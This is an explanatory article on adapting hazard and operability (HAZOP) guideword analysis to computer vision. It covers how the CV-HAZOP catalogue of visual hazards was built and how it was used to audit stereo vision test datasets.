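# Guideword hazard analysis of computer vision and learned perception systems

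## Guideword analysis and camera perception: the basic ideas

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a method for finding what can go wrong in a system before anyone relies on it. A small team of specialists goes through a description of the system part by part. For each part, the team lists the properties that matter, such as pressure or speed, which are called parameters. It then combines each parameter with a fixed set of short prompts called guidewords, such as "no", "more" and "reverse". Each combination suggests a way the system could depart from its design, and the team works out what might cause that departure and what its consequences would be.

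Chemical engineers developed guideword analysis for plants with pipes and tanks. Since about 2015, researchers have also applied it to computer vision, the branch of computing that extracts information from images, and to the perception systems that cars and robots use to sense their surroundings. Most of these systems are now learned, meaning that engineers train a neural network on many example images rather than write rules for recognising a pedestrian.

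### HAZOP in a chemical plant

HAZOP was developed at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British company, when process plants were growing quickly and some were performing badly. *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (Crawley, 2018) describes a para-xylene plant that took about three years to reach full capacity and a vinyl acetate plant that closed permanently within six months of start-up. Crawley traces the idea to 1964, when ICI engineers questioned the design of a phenol plant step by step, and dates the first trial of the full method to 1968. A published guide followed in 1977. In 2001, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a standard for use in any industry, with a second edition in 2016.

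The usual teaching example is a pipe. BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), the British printing of the first IEC edition, describes a small plant in which two pumps deliver materials A and B to a reactor to make a product. A must always be in excess of B, or the reactor may explode. The team selects one part of the plant, the line that carries A from its tank to the reactor, and writes down what the line is supposed to do (its design intent), which is to transfer A continuously at a higher rate than B.

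With flow as the parameter and "no" as the guideword, the deviation is that no A flows. Possible causes are a stopped pump or a blocked line. The consequence is an explosion, because B keeps arriving. The plant drawing shows no safeguard, so the team judges this unacceptable and asks for a flow meter on the line, with an alarm and an automatic trip that stops pump B when the flow of A drops too low. The team then moves on to the next guideword.

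| Guideword | General meaning | Deviation in the line for A | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Complete negation of the intent | No transfer of A | Pump stopped, line blocked | Explosion |
| More | Quantitative increase | Flow too high | Wrong impeller or pump | Lower yield, excess A in the product |
| Less | Quantitative decrease | Flow too low | Partial blockage, leak, weak pump | Explosion |
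| As well as | Something extra happens | Some of A escapes on the way | Leaking valve or gland | Pollution, possible explosion |
| Part of | Only some of the intent happens | None recorded | – | – |
| Reverse | Logical opposite | Material flows back into the tank | Reactor pressure above pump pressure | Contaminated supply tank |
| Other than | Complete substitution | A goes somewhere else entirely | Fractured line | Pollution, possible explosion |

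Later rows can correct earlier ones. Under "as well as", the team in the example realises that A might leak out of the line, so it asks for the flow sensor to be as close to the reactor as possible. A sensor near the tank would show normal flow even when too little A was reaching the reactor.

The gap beside "part of" is normal. IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) treats the exercise as a matrix of guidewords and parameters in which some cells stay empty because they yield no credible deviation. It also offers four more guidewords for time and order ("early", "late", "before", "after"), and teams may add their own if they settle the list before the sessions begin. Vision researchers later added guidewords for position in space.

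Failure mode and effects analysis starts from a component failure and works forward to its effect on the system. Fault tree analysis starts from one unwanted outcome and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it. HAZOP starts between the two, from a departure from the design intent, and works back to causes and forward to consequences.

The method's known limits also apply to vision. BSI warns that no study can guarantee to find every hazard, that a team examines only what appears on the drawing, and that examining parts one at a time can miss hazards that arise between them. The results also depend heavily on the team, usually four to seven people under a leader with no close tie to the design. Guiochet (2016) notes in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* that there is no systematic procedure for adapting the guidewords to a new field, so the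 quality of the adaptation depends on the expertise of whoever makes it. The choice of parameters matters just as much, and it is harder for a photograph of a street than for a pipe, where the parameters are fairly obvious.

### From light to a list of objects

When a car approaches a pedestrian at dusk, light from a street lamp may travel through the air to the pedestrian's coat, and a little of it reflects into the car's camera. The lens focuses this light onto a sensor, a grid of light-sensitive cells. Each cell collects light for a fraction of a second, and the electronics convert the amount into a number, which in an 8-bit grey image runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The camera's software may then reduce noise or correct lens distortion. The vision algorithm takes the resulting grid of numbers and might output a rectangle around the pedestrian, a label and a confidence score. Other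 software tracks the rectangle from image to image, estimates distance and speed, and decides whether to brake.

Information can be lost anywhere along this chain. Fog scatters the light, a raindrop on the lens bends it, a long exposure blurs the image, and the network may never have been trained on an image of a person carrying a mattress.

Testers judge the output by comparing it with the correct answer, called the ground truth, which they store with each test image. They may draw it by hand or take it from another instrument such as a laser scanner, and for a computer-generated image they can read it from the scene model. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) formally defines the task as a function T that assigns to every image x the correct set of boxes T(x). A real detector is another function C, built to approximate T, and a misperception is any image x for which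 C(x) differs from T(x). A false negative is a real object that C leaves out, and a false positive is a detection that matches no real object.

The danger of such errors depends partly on how far away the missed object is and how long the error lasts, so counting them is not enough. Missing a vehicle just ahead may cause a crash, while missing one far away may have no effect. If a car is waiting to turn left and its detector misses an oncoming vehicle in a single image, the planning software may be unaffected, but several misses in a row can cause the car to start turning. Salay and colleagues therefore define patterns of error. One such pattern covers every drive in which at least 30 percent of the recorded moments contain a missed object within 20 metres.

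Two vision tasks besides object detection come up often in guideword studies. Stereo vision measures distance with two cameras side by side. An algorithm finds the same point of the scene in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them, a quantity called the disparity. For aligned cameras the distance Z follows from

Z = f × B / d

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the spacing of the cameras and d the disparity in pixels. With f = 700 and cameras half a metre apart, a disparity of 35 pixels means 10 metres and one of 7 pixels means 50 metres. A disparity one pixel too small adds about 30 centimetres to the nearer distance and more than 8 metres to the farther one. The hard part is the matching. On a blank wall every point resembles its neighbours, on a fence the same pattern repeats, and a reflection shifts between the two images differently from the surface that carries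 it.

In semantic segmentation the algorithm gives every pixel a class, such as road, sky or person. The common score is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For one class, let TP be the number of pixels that the algorithm correctly gave that class, FP the number it gave that class wrongly, and FN the number of that class it missed. Then

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

which is the overlap of the predicted and true areas divided by their combined area. The mIoU is the average over all N classes:

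mIoU = (IoU₁ + IoU₂ + … + IoU_N) / N

Suppose 95 percent of an image is road and 5 percent is people, and an algorithm labels everything as road. It gets 95 percent of the pixels right, but its IoU is 0.95 for road and 0 for people, so its mIoU is only 0.475. Averaging over classes stops large, easy surfaces from hiding a total failure on small classes. The score still doesn't depend on where an error lies, so missing a person on the pavement lowers it as much as missing one of equal size in the lane ahead.

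### Unsafe with nothing broken

Safety engineering has traditionally dealt with faults, such as a stopped pump, a loose wire or a bug in a program. The car industry's ISO 26262 standard covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. But a car can fail to detect a white lorry against a bright sky even when its camera is intact and its software runs exactly as written.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued a companion standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), to deal with such cases. It covers the risk that remains when a system works as built but is still not good enough. The standard calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency. The weakness may lie in the specification, for instance if it omits an uncommon road sign, or in the technology, for instance if a sensor has limited range.

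An insufficiency can stay dormant for years until something in the world, called a triggering condition, activates it. In an example from ISO (2022), a car on a highway brakes hard because its automatic emergency braking system has classified a road sign as a vehicle ahead. The insufficiency is the classifier's poor accuracy, and the triggering condition is whatever made this sign look like a vehicle. HAZOP suits this kind of problem because it starts from a deviation, which does not require a broken part. For example, applying the guideword "more" to the brightness of a light source gives glare.

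Whether a condition matters also depends on the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the makers designed the system, which can include places, times, weather, traffic and speed. Heavy snow is outside the domain of a system designed for dry motorways, so the system need not drive through it, but a person or a machine still has to recognise that the snow has begun.

That last requirement is at issue in a US investigation. In October 2024 the road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into Tesla's driver assistance system, FSD, after reports of four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. By the time NHTSA raised the inquiry to a full engineering analysis, it had listed nine crashes. It suspects that FSD fails to detect when poor visibility has degraded its performance and to warn the driver in time. NHTSA's *Information Request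 ID EA26002-01* (2026) shows that the agency was still collecting evidence from Tesla in July 2026. A search for component faults alone would miss glare and fog, because they are conditions outside the system.

The first full edition of ISO 21448 appeared in 2022. It replaced a provisional specification from 2019 and widened the scope to every level of driving automation. ISO is revising the standard and began studying a working draft on 3 July 2026.

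### Why nobody can test every image

ISO 21448 requires developers to evaluate the scenarios they know about and also to estimate the risk from those they do not. The obvious way to leave nothing unknown would be to test every possible input, and for a camera a short calculation rules that out. A small grey image of 640 by 480 pixels has 307,200 pixels, and each can take 256 values independently of the rest. The number of different images is

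256^(640 × 480) ≈ 10^739811

The exponent comes from multiplying 307,200 by the base-10 logarithm of 256, about 2.408. A computer that had checked a billion images every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^27 by now. Colour, higher resolution and video increase the number of possible images.

Almost all of these images are meaningless noise that no camera will ever record, but even if only one in 10^700000 were realistic, more than 10^39000 realistic images would remain.

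Software testers usually handle a large input space by dividing the inputs into equivalence classes, groups that the program should handle alike, and testing one member of each. The classes for a tax calculator are easy to define because the law sets the income brackets. For vision, nobody has found a mathematical description of all images that show a tree, let alone of all images that show no car. Descriptions in ordinary words are easier to produce, but somebody must then decide which differences count, such as whether a wet tree belongs in a separate class from a dry one, and how to classify a tree in a mirror.

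In practice, developers test on a sample, often collected by driving around with a camera. This yields hours of ordinary road and very few of the situations that cause trouble. Public benchmarks do not fill the gap, because they rank algorithms on a fixed set of images, and an algorithm can rank first without being tested on low sun on a wet road. Adding more images of the same kind adds no new difficulty. Anyone who wants to use test results as evidence of safety therefore has to determine what the test data should contain and how much of it is enough to support a conclusion.

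## How the CV-HAZOP catalogue of visual hazards was built

One way to decide what test images should contain is to list everything that could make a vision algorithm fail and check the images against the list. A group at the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology in Vienna wrote such a list, CV-HAZOP, by carrying out a HAZOP on computer vision as a whole. It catalogues visual hazards, which are situations or relations in a scene, or effects in the camera, that can make a vision algorithm perform worse. The catalogue is generic, so anyone testing a particular system first has to pick out the entries that apply to its task.

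R3-COP, a project in the European ARTEMIS programme for embedded systems, funded the work. AIT (2014) presented an early version of the catalogue on a poster, together with software for generating test images. AIT argued that conditions that caused trouble for earlier systems are likely to cause trouble for new ones, so a record of them makes testing more efficient.

Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues published the full method and the list of hazards in *CV-HAZOP* in 2015. They preferred HAZOP to failure mode and effects analysis and fault tree analysis because it works even when analysts initially know little about the system. This suited their purpose because "any vision algorithm" has no list of parts whose failures an engineer could check one by one. They also valued HAZOP's guidewords as a source of ideas that the other methods lack.

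### Vision as a flow of information

A HAZOP team at a plant works from a drawing of the pipes and tanks, but the Vienna team had to make its own diagram of how a vision system works. The diagram had to include the scene in front of the camera, because many vision failures start there.

In this drawing, information takes the place of the liquid in the pipe. Zendel and colleagues use "information" in the everyday sense of data that somebody has given a meaning, not for the quantity engineers measure in bits. The scene holds all the information an algorithm would need for its task. This information can reach the camera only as light, and some of it disappears or changes as light leaves its source and bounces around the scene. The camera loses more when it turns the light into numbers, and the algorithm may lose still more, for example through rounding errors.

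Light carries the information outside the system under test, and digital data carries it inside. At every transition, some or all of the information can be lost, change form or mix with something else. A hazard is any circumstance or relation that causes such a loss.

The team files each hazard under the place where it first arises, because every hazard eventually affects the algorithm's output and sorting by output would put nearly everything under "wrong result". Fog is filed under the air and a smear on the lens under the optics, even if both cause the same missed pedestrian.

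One symptom can therefore have several entries. The *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, a copy of the list that other researchers annotated for their own project, has separate entries for overexposure caused by an overly strong lamp (ID 125), a bright reflection near the camera (ID 707), too wide an aperture (ID 1043) and too long an exposure (ID 1120). This helps an engineer looking for causes but is less convenient for someone sorting finished test images, who may not be able to tell which of the four causes produced a washed-out picture.

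The team drew on three bodies of theory for the model. Information theory supplied the overall chain, in which a transmitter sends a message, noise degrades it on the way, and a receiver picks up the result.

The sampling theorem covers the step from a continuous world to separate measurements. To capture a signal without ambiguity, a device must sample it at more than twice the highest frequency that the signal contains:

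f_sample > 2 × f_max

A camera samples in time, at a fixed number of images per second, and in space, through its grid of pixels. If a wheel with one white spoke turns 28 times a second and a camera films it at 30 images a second, the spoke makes slightly less than a full turn between images, so the wheel appears to turn backwards twice a second. This effect is called aliasing. ID 357 describes it for any object that rotates at more than half the frame rate, and the hazard is that the algorithm uses the apparent frequency instead of the real one. The spatial version is the moiré pattern that appears on striped clothing or brick walls (ID 1091).

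The rendering equation comes from computer graphics, where programmers use it to calculate what a virtual camera would record. In its usual modern form it is

L_out(x, ω) = L_emit(x, ω) + ∫ f(x, ω′, ω) L_in(x, ω′) cos θ dω′

The light leaving a point x in direction ω is the light the point emits plus the light it reflects. To find the reflected part, the program adds up the light L_in arriving from every direction ω′. It weights each contribution by f, which describes how strongly the surface reflects light from ω′ towards ω, and by the cosine of the angle θ at which the light strikes.

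Each term corresponds to something that can deviate. L_emit depends on the light sources and f on the surfaces of objects. L_in is mostly light from other surfaces, so the equation is recursive. A vision model has the same recursion, because light may bounce between several objects before it reaches the camera. The standard equation leaves out fog and dust, which the team's model covers separately.

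### Seven locations and their parameters

The team divided the chain into locations, the parts that a HAZOP examines one at a time. Light starts at a light source and crosses a medium, such as air or water. It then either meets an object or reaches the observer, the team's word for the camera. The last location is the algorithm.

The team split two of these parts. Because of the loop in the model, they added a separate location called "objects", in the plural, for effects between several objects, such as one hiding another. They also divided the observer into optomechanics (the lens system and where it points) and electronics (the sensor and its settings). In a short article about the project, Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger count only five locations because they leave out both splits.

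Each location has its own set of parameters, which has to describe it adequately. Too few parameters leave gaps, and too many take extra time and produce duplicates. The study used 52 parameters in total. The table shows how the annotated copy arranges them and how many rows it has under each location.

| Location | Parameters | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| Light sources | Number, position, area, spectrum, texture, intensity, beam properties, wave properties | 178 |
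| Medium | Transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties, particles | 97 |
| Object | Position, size, orientation, complexity, level of detail, spectrum, texture, reflectance, transparency, wave properties | 261 |
| Objects | Number, positions, occlusion, shadowing, reflectance, transparency, wave | 235 |
| Observer: optomechanics | Number, field of view, viewing orientation, viewing position, transparency, spectrum, number of lenses, lens geometry, focusing, aperture, wave property, optical point spread function | 348 |
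| Observer: electronics | Include exposure and shutter, resolution, spectral efficiency, quality, quantisation and sampling | 351 together with the algorithm |
| Algorithm | Include models, calibration, real-time performance, runtime environment | See electronics |

The texture of a light source is the pattern of bright and dark in the light it gives off, as with a projector, and its intensity scales the brightness of that pattern. The optical point spread function describes how far the lens spreads a single point of light across the image. "Models" covers whatever the algorithm assumes about the world, including what it learned in training.

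The list of parameters also changed over time. The 2014 poster listed the same eight parameters for light sources as the later version, except that it had beam width, the opening angle of the beam, instead of beam properties. The later term also covers a beam that points the wrong way (ID 147) or a lamp that produces several beams (ID 144).

The medium is a good example of how the team chose parameters, because it has only five and most people would think of only one or two:

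- **Transparency** is the factor by which the medium dims light, for each wavelength and unit of distance.
- **Spectrum** is the colour of the medium, meaning which wavelengths it absorbs. This may depend on direction.
- **Texture** comes from uneven density or from a surface, such as waves on water.
- **Wave properties** are polarisation and coherence.
- **Particles** covers the effects of the particles that make up the medium.

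Transparency is a factor per unit of distance, so its effect compounds with distance. If fog lets through 98 percent of the light per metre, the fraction left after d metres is 0.98^d, or about 67 percent at 20 metres and 13 percent at 100 metres. ID 194 describes a medium that becomes less transparent with distance, making distant objects too faint to detect.

### Seventeen guidewords

The team kept the seven guidewords of the plant HAZOP and added ten, five for space and five for time. Some of the time guidewords were not new, since the IEC standard already has optional guidewords for time and order. Each extra guideword adds work for every parameter, so the team tried to avoid overlapping ones.

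| Group | Guideword | Example from vision |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | A surface reflects no light at all |
| | More | The light has a higher average frequency than expected |
| | Less | The medium is thinner than expected |
| | As well as | Two lights shine on the same object |
| | Part of | One object hides part of another |
| | Reverse | A light source casts a shadow instead of giving light |
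| | Other than | A light source emits a different pattern of light |
| Spatial | Where else | Light reaches the sensor from an unexpected direction |
| | Spatial periodic | A light source projects a repeating pattern |
| | Spatial aperiodic | The texture of an object is random |
| | Close / remote | Distant objects appear too small |
| | In front of / behind | One object completely hides another |
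| Temporal | Early / late | The camera's iris opens too early |
| | Before / after | The flash fires after the exposure has ended |
| | Faster / slower | An object moves faster than expected |
| | Temporal periodic | A light flickers regularly, 50 times a second |
| | Temporal aperiodic | A light source cuts out at random |

Each pair counts once toward the total of 17. "Early" and "late" compare an event with a schedule, while "before" and "after" compare it with another event. But the published list also puts events that come too early under "before" (ID 39) and events that come too late under "after" (ID 41).

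In a plant, the guideword "more" means more than the written design intent. A street scene has no such intent, so the team measured deviations against what is expected, and the phrase "than expected" appears throughout the list. Because the catalogue is meant for any task, its users have to define what is expected for their own. A dark scene that is a deviation for a factory robot may be routine for a night-time security camera.

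The reliance on expectations also fits poorly with the definition of a hazard as lost information, because some entries describe images that are better than planned. Under "more" and sensor quality, the image has less noise than expected, and an algorithm that tries to remove sensor faults adds errors (ID 1215). Under "no" and occlusion, no object hides another, and the algorithm has to handle more clutter (ID 606). In both cases the light delivers plenty of information, and the hazard arises because the algorithm was built on assumptions that no longer hold.

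### A year of filling in combinations

With 52 parameters and 17 guidewords, the team had

52 × 17 = 884

combinations to consider. They ended up with 947 entries, which is possible because one combination can have several meanings. For example, "no" applied to the position of a light source can mean that nobody knows where the light is (ID 16). An algorithm that cannot connect a shadow to its light source may then report the shadow as an object. But "no" can also mean that the light has no finite position because it is effectively infinitely far away, as the sun is (ID 17). Its rays are then parallel, and a computer-generated scene that relies on this approximation may have shadows that differ from real ones.

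The 884 combinations yielded 947 entries, an average of about 1.07 each. Some yielded none, so the average for the rest must be higher.

For each combination, an analyst went through three steps:

1. Find at least one meaning, a concrete way in which the parameter could deviate as the guideword suggests.
2. Work out the direct consequences of that deviation for the system.
3. Decide which hazards follow from the consequences.

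The distinction between a consequence and a hazard matters because a consequence may be harmless or even helpful. For example, if a lens keeps a greater range of distances in focus than expected (ID 1011), the background looks as sharp as the foreground. Many algorithms would benefit from this consequence, but it is a hazard for an algorithm that uses blur to separate the foreground from the background.

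Three of the guidewords, applied to the particles in the medium, led the analysts to three kinds of light scattering. "More" gave particles larger than the wavelength of light, which scatter it geometrically (ID 245). "Less" gave particles smaller than the wavelength, which cause Rayleigh scattering and change the colour of transmitted light (ID 251). "As well as" gave particles about the same size as the wavelength, which cause Mie scattering and a foggy image (ID 254). A team that had only listed "fog" as a hazard might not have distinguished a change of colour from a loss of contrast.

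The work, including meetings, took a year. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that nine experts took part. The experts had backgrounds in testing, safety analysis and computer vision, and some came from outside the institute: from Siemens, the Fraunhofer research organisation and a group in Heidelberg. At least three of the four authors covered each location.

Whereas a plant HAZOP team discusses each deviation together, several people working on CV-HAZOP first went through the same combinations separately, then compared, discussed and merged their results. They counted a combination as meaningful if even one of them had found an interpretation. Working separately probably preserved some unusual ideas that a meeting would have dropped, but the rule also admitted hazards that few systems will ever encounter.

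### Glare, occlusion and reflection

Each entry records the location, parameter, guideword, meaning, consequence and hazard. The team later gave every entry a hazard ID for exact reference and added an example from a particular application, such as stereo vision or face detection. The annotated copy uses "risk" for "hazard" and has no column for examples, so the examples in the last row of this table are not from the list.

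| | Glare | Occlusion | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard ID | 481 | 617 | 706 |
| Location | Object | Objects | Objects |
| Parameter | Reflectance | Occlusion | Reflectance |
| Guideword | As well as | Part of | Close |
| Meaning | An object has both a shiny and a dull surface | Something partly hides an object | A reflecting object is closer to the camera than expected |
| Consequence | Diffuse reflection with a highlight | The visible parts look different from the whole | Reflections are larger or brighter than expected |
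| Hazard | Glare distorts the recognition of the object | The algorithm confuses the partial view with another object | The algorithm treats the mirrored scene as real |
| Illustration | Sunlight on the chrome trim of a matt black van | A cyclist behind a parked car, with only head and shoulders visible | A person behind a delivery robot, reflected in a shop window ahead |

For glare, the analyst starts with the reflectance of a single object. A dull surface scatters light in all directions, while a shiny one sends most of it in one direction. The guideword "as well as" suggests something extra, which is naturally read as a surface that does both. Such an object looks ordinary from most angles but has an intense highlight from a few. ID 482 has the same meaning but a different hazard, local overexposure. A pixel at its maximum value of 255 holds no information about the surface beneath the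 highlight.

Glare also occurs when the sun shines straight into the lens, as in the crashes that led to NHTSA's inquiry. The list puts this kind of glare under the position of light sources, with the guideword "in front of" (IDs 45 to 48), because the deviation begins with the light source rather than an object. The effects include overexposed parts of the image, reflections inside the optics, and blooming, in which charge from overfilled pixels spills into neighbouring ones.

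Several guidewords lead to occlusion. "More" gives a scene in which more objects hide one another than expected, so fewer details are visible (ID 608). "Part of" gives the partly hidden object listed in the table. "Close" gives a near object that completely hides a distant one (ID 631). The analysts also arrived at occlusion through a different parameter, the positions of objects. They interpreted "No" as no difference in position, so one object lies exactly behind another and the algorithm misses it (ID 565).

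The hazards in these entries differ. A system may label a partly hidden cyclist as a pedestrian, whereas it misses a fully hidden one, and the two errors require different test images. Still, IDs 565 and 631 describe nearly the same picture. Such overlap is normal in a HAZOP and useful, because an analyst who overlooks a hazard under one guideword may find it under another. It also means that the catalogue has more entries than distinct hazards.

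The entries on reflection show how "object" differs from "objects". A single very shiny object can make reflected things look real (ID 479). When there are more reflections between objects than expected, the image contains several views of one scene, and the algorithm may calculate wrong positions (ID 687). The guideword "reverse" produced an entry especially relevant to robots, in which the camera sees itself or its own machine in a mirror and the algorithm mistakes the reflection for another object (ID 694).

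### Combinations that yielded little

Zendel and colleagues calculated, for each location and guideword, the share of combinations that had at least one meaning. The standard guidewords had high shares at most locations. The low shares were mostly for the added guidewords.

"Close" and "remote" do not apply to the camera's electronics, since the noise level of a chip is not near to or far from anything. Spatial guidewords also made no sense for a number of parameters at other locations. The temporal guidewords suited the medium and the optomechanics poorly. For example, a lens hardly changes shape while the camera is working, although the analysts found an entry for lenses that change with age or environmental conditions (ID 1001).

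Some of the interpretations look forced. Under "faster", the list includes relativistic effects for fast-moving light sources and objects (IDs 55 and 306). "Reverse" applied to exposure gives a sensor that emits light instead of receiving it (ID 1130). Neither would cause a car to miss a pedestrian, but going through every combination produces such entries.

Zendel and colleagues argue that even the poorly fitting guidewords helped analysts find interpretations that would otherwise have been hard to think of. This is their judgement, since they did not compare their list with one written without guidewords. A few entries make it plausible. According to one, dirt on the lenses is especially harmful in stereo vision because it will almost certainly differ between the two cameras and spoil the matching (ID 926). Another, which came from applying "after" to the algorithm's models, is that if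 a system keeps learning while in use, dangerous situations that occur repeatedly may eventually count as normal (ID 1380).

### From 947 entries to 1,470 rows

The authors planned to add lessons from evaluations, tests and systems already in operation to the 2015 list. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger invited anyone to contribute improvements and promised to maintain the list and moderate changes.

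The team's later totals are hard to reconcile. Murschitz (2018), in *Testing Robustness of Computer Vision Systems*, reports about 1,500 potential weaknesses, while Zendel (2023), in *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*, reports over 1,000 entries. The annotated copy has 1,470 rows, numbered from ID 0 to ID 1469. Taken at face value, these numbers would mean that the catalogue grew by more than half in three years and may then have shrunk.

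A difference in counting is a more likely explanation. The annotated copy often spreads one meaning over several rows, with a separate row for each consequence or hazard. IDs 631 to 635 all describe a hiding object that is closer than expected, but only the first has a consequence and a hazard beside it. Many other rows contain only a cross-reference such as "See Less". A few contain only the word "MISSING", including three for the position of light sources (IDs 34 to 36), so this version was still unfinished in places.

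The hazard IDs support the same explanation. In 2016 the team still gave the total as 947 but cited IDs as high as 1123, and those IDs match the rows in the annotated copy. The list therefore had more rows than entries within a year of its publication. The figures of 1,470 and about 1,500 probably count rows, so they are weak evidence that anyone found hundreds of new hazards after 2015.

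## Checking test datasets against the catalogue

The Vienna group used the catalogue in 2015 and 2017 to find out which hazards were missing from stereo vision datasets. The second audit used a much shorter and more exact list, because different analysts had interpreted the same generic entry differently.

### The audit procedure

The method that Zendel and colleagues proposed in 2015 amounts to five steps:

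1. Define the task and the domain. The task is what the algorithm should compute, and the domain is the range of conditions in which it should work.
2. Go through the generic catalogue and drop every entry that does not apply.
3. Reword the remaining entries where they are too general for the task.
4. Look for at least one image in the dataset that contains each hazard, and record which image it is.
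5. List the hazards for which there is no image. The text of each such entry is a rough specification for a new test image.

The first three steps produce a task checklist. A team with a similar task can start from an existing checklist instead of the whole catalogue. In the fourth step, a yes or no for each image is usually enough, though evaluators may also outline the affected area.

The result is a number, the hazard coverage:

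hazard coverage = relevant entries with at least one example in the dataset / all relevant entries

If a checklist has 200 relevant entries and a dataset has examples of 140, the dataset's coverage is 70 percent. Ten thousand more images of a sunny motorway would not change this figure, which is an advantage over counting images. But a single example counts as much as a thousand, and every entry has the same weight, so a dataset loses as much for lacking the coloured rings of an oil slick (ID 758) as for lacking fog.

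### Three stereo datasets in 2015

The task in the first audit was to calculate a disparity for every pixel from two aligned cameras. To keep the work manageable, the team considered only grey images, assumed that both cameras took their images at exactly the same moment and ignored earlier images. The domain was broad and included indoor rooms and roads, with snow, fog and rain.

Six computer vision experts, some of them new to the catalogue, sorted its 947 entries. They judged 552 inapplicable and could not decide on another 106 from the images alone, because these required background knowledge. They judged the remaining 289 relevant and reworded about a fifth of them.

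The evaluators divided these entries evenly among themselves and searched three datasets. Middlebury 2006 and Middlebury 2014 contain indoor scenes, and KITTI contains road scenes recorded from a car. Evaluators had to mark each assigned hazard at least once in every dataset that contained it, but not every occurrence, because that would have taken too long. The software showed the images in random order so that those at the start of a dataset did not get more attention than the rest.

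| Dataset | Image pairs | Pairs with a marked hazard | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 19 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 17 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | 194 | 62 | 76 | 26% |

Zendel and colleagues published the counts but not the shares, which are the number of hazards found divided by 289. Adding the 106 undecided entries to the denominator would lower the shares to about 9, 14 and 19 percent.

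KITTI had the most hazards because it was the largest dataset and the team that recorded it had the least control over the scene. Some of its hazards were flaws in the recording, such as motion blur and reflections on the windscreen. But KITTI had only a third more hazards than Middlebury 2014, despite having more than eight times as many image pairs.

Most of the hazards found involved overexposure, underexposure, surfaces with little texture, or occlusion. All three datasets lacked many effects caused by the medium, the sensor, and several light sources acting together.

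The counts probably overstate the variety somewhat. A later journal version of the study, which Zendel reprints in his thesis, lists eight separate IDs for overexposure among the hazards found. These include the four described earlier, which look alike in a finished picture, so one washed-out image could have served as the example for more than one entry.

### Rewriting the entries for stereo vision

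Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, tried to remove this ambiguity before searching any more images. They agreed on a single description for each relevant entry, stating as precisely as possible what a test image had to show, and merged duplicates. In their experience, such a list needs another revision after analysts first use it, because the remaining misunderstandings become apparent only then.

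They left out most hazards that involve time, which reduced the catalogue to about 750 candidates. Removing those with no bearing on stereo vision left about 350. In discussion they found some of these too extreme for rooms and roads, and many others turned out to be duplicates once worded the same way. The final checklist had 117 entries, about an eighth of the original 947.

Many of the new descriptions depend on the geometry of two cameras. If the cameras are aligned, a point in the left image appears somewhere on the same row of the right image. This row is the epipolar line, and the algorithm searches for a match only there. A lamp reflected in a mirror is therefore a problem for stereo vision mainly when the lamp and its reflection share a row. The new version of ID 6 includes this condition and gives the example of a candle on a table with a large mirror directly behind it.

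The two glare entries with the same meaning, IDs 481 and 482, also became easier to tell apart in the stereo checklist. There, ID 481 is a large glare spot that hides different parts of the object in the left and right images, while ID 482 is one that hides the same parts in both. An analyst can see this difference by comparing the two images.

Rewriting could also change the hazard itself. ID 63 originally described a light source that moves faster than expected and so gives too little light at any one place. The stereo version describes a long, thin light source, such as a neon tube, with an unusually long overexposed area. A neon tube on a ceiling does not move, though the team may have reasoned that a fast-moving light looks like a streak in a still image.

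### What counted as an example

The 2017 paper surveyed 28 stereo datasets. For the audit, the team chose those that were public, came with ground truth and had at least ten test images. This left five groups: the Middlebury datasets, both editions of KITTI, Sintel (made from an animated film), HCI (difficult road scenes) and Freiburg (computer-generated scenes). The team left out two recent datasets, Oxford RobotCar and SYNTHIA, because each had more than 100,000 images, too many to process in the time available. At least two people analysed each dataset.

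An image had to meet two conditions in addition to matching the description:

- **Affected area.** The hazard had to take up enough of the image to affect the result, for example 1/64 of it. That is a rectangle one eighth as wide and one eighth as high as the image, or about 155 by 47 pixels in a KITTI image of 1,242 by 375. The algorithm's score is an average over the whole image, so a smaller area would hardly change it.
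- **Ground truth.** The dataset had to contain valid correct answers for the affected area.

If several images qualified, analysts preferred one that contained no other hazard. If there was no such image, they chose the one in which the hazard was strongest.

The condition on ground truth makes the audit more likely to exclude hazards that disturb both the cameras and the instrument used to measure ground truth. KITTI's ground truth comes from a laser scanner, and reflections, glass and very dark materials disturb the scanner as well as the cameras. In the first audit, about 46 percent of all KITTI pixels had ground truth, but only 37 percent of those inside the outlined hazards did.

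### Five datasets and 117 hazards

HCI, Freiburg and Sintel each had accepted examples of 16 hazards, and KITTI and Middlebury each had 14, so each dataset covered only 12 to 14 percent of the checklist. Together they covered more because they contained different hazards. The team reported finding 48 hazards, or 41 percent, in at least one dataset and 50 in none.

These figures leave 19 hazards unaccounted for. The paper's supplement, which Zendel also reprints, explains most of the gap. It lists every example the analysts proposed, including those they later disputed because the area was too small, ground truth was missing or the experts disagreed. Counting the IDs in these lists gives 47 hazards with an accepted example, 21 with only disputed ones and 49 with none. These counts add up to 117 but differ slightly from the paper's totals, and the supplement doesn't explain why.

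The lists contain 76 accepted examples and 65 disputed ones, so nearly half of the proposed examples did not count. HCI alone accounts for 30 of the disputed ones. If the team had accepted them all, the combined coverage would have been 58 percent instead of about 40.

Sorting the same lists by location shows where the gaps were:

| Location | Entries | Accepted example | Only disputed examples | No example |
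|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light sources | 19 | 12 | 2 | 5 |
| Medium | 10 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Object | 25 | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| Objects | 29 | 11 | 8 | 10 |
| Observer: optomechanics | 25 | 9 | 2 | 14 |
| Observer: electronics | 9 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 117 | 47 | 21 | 49 |

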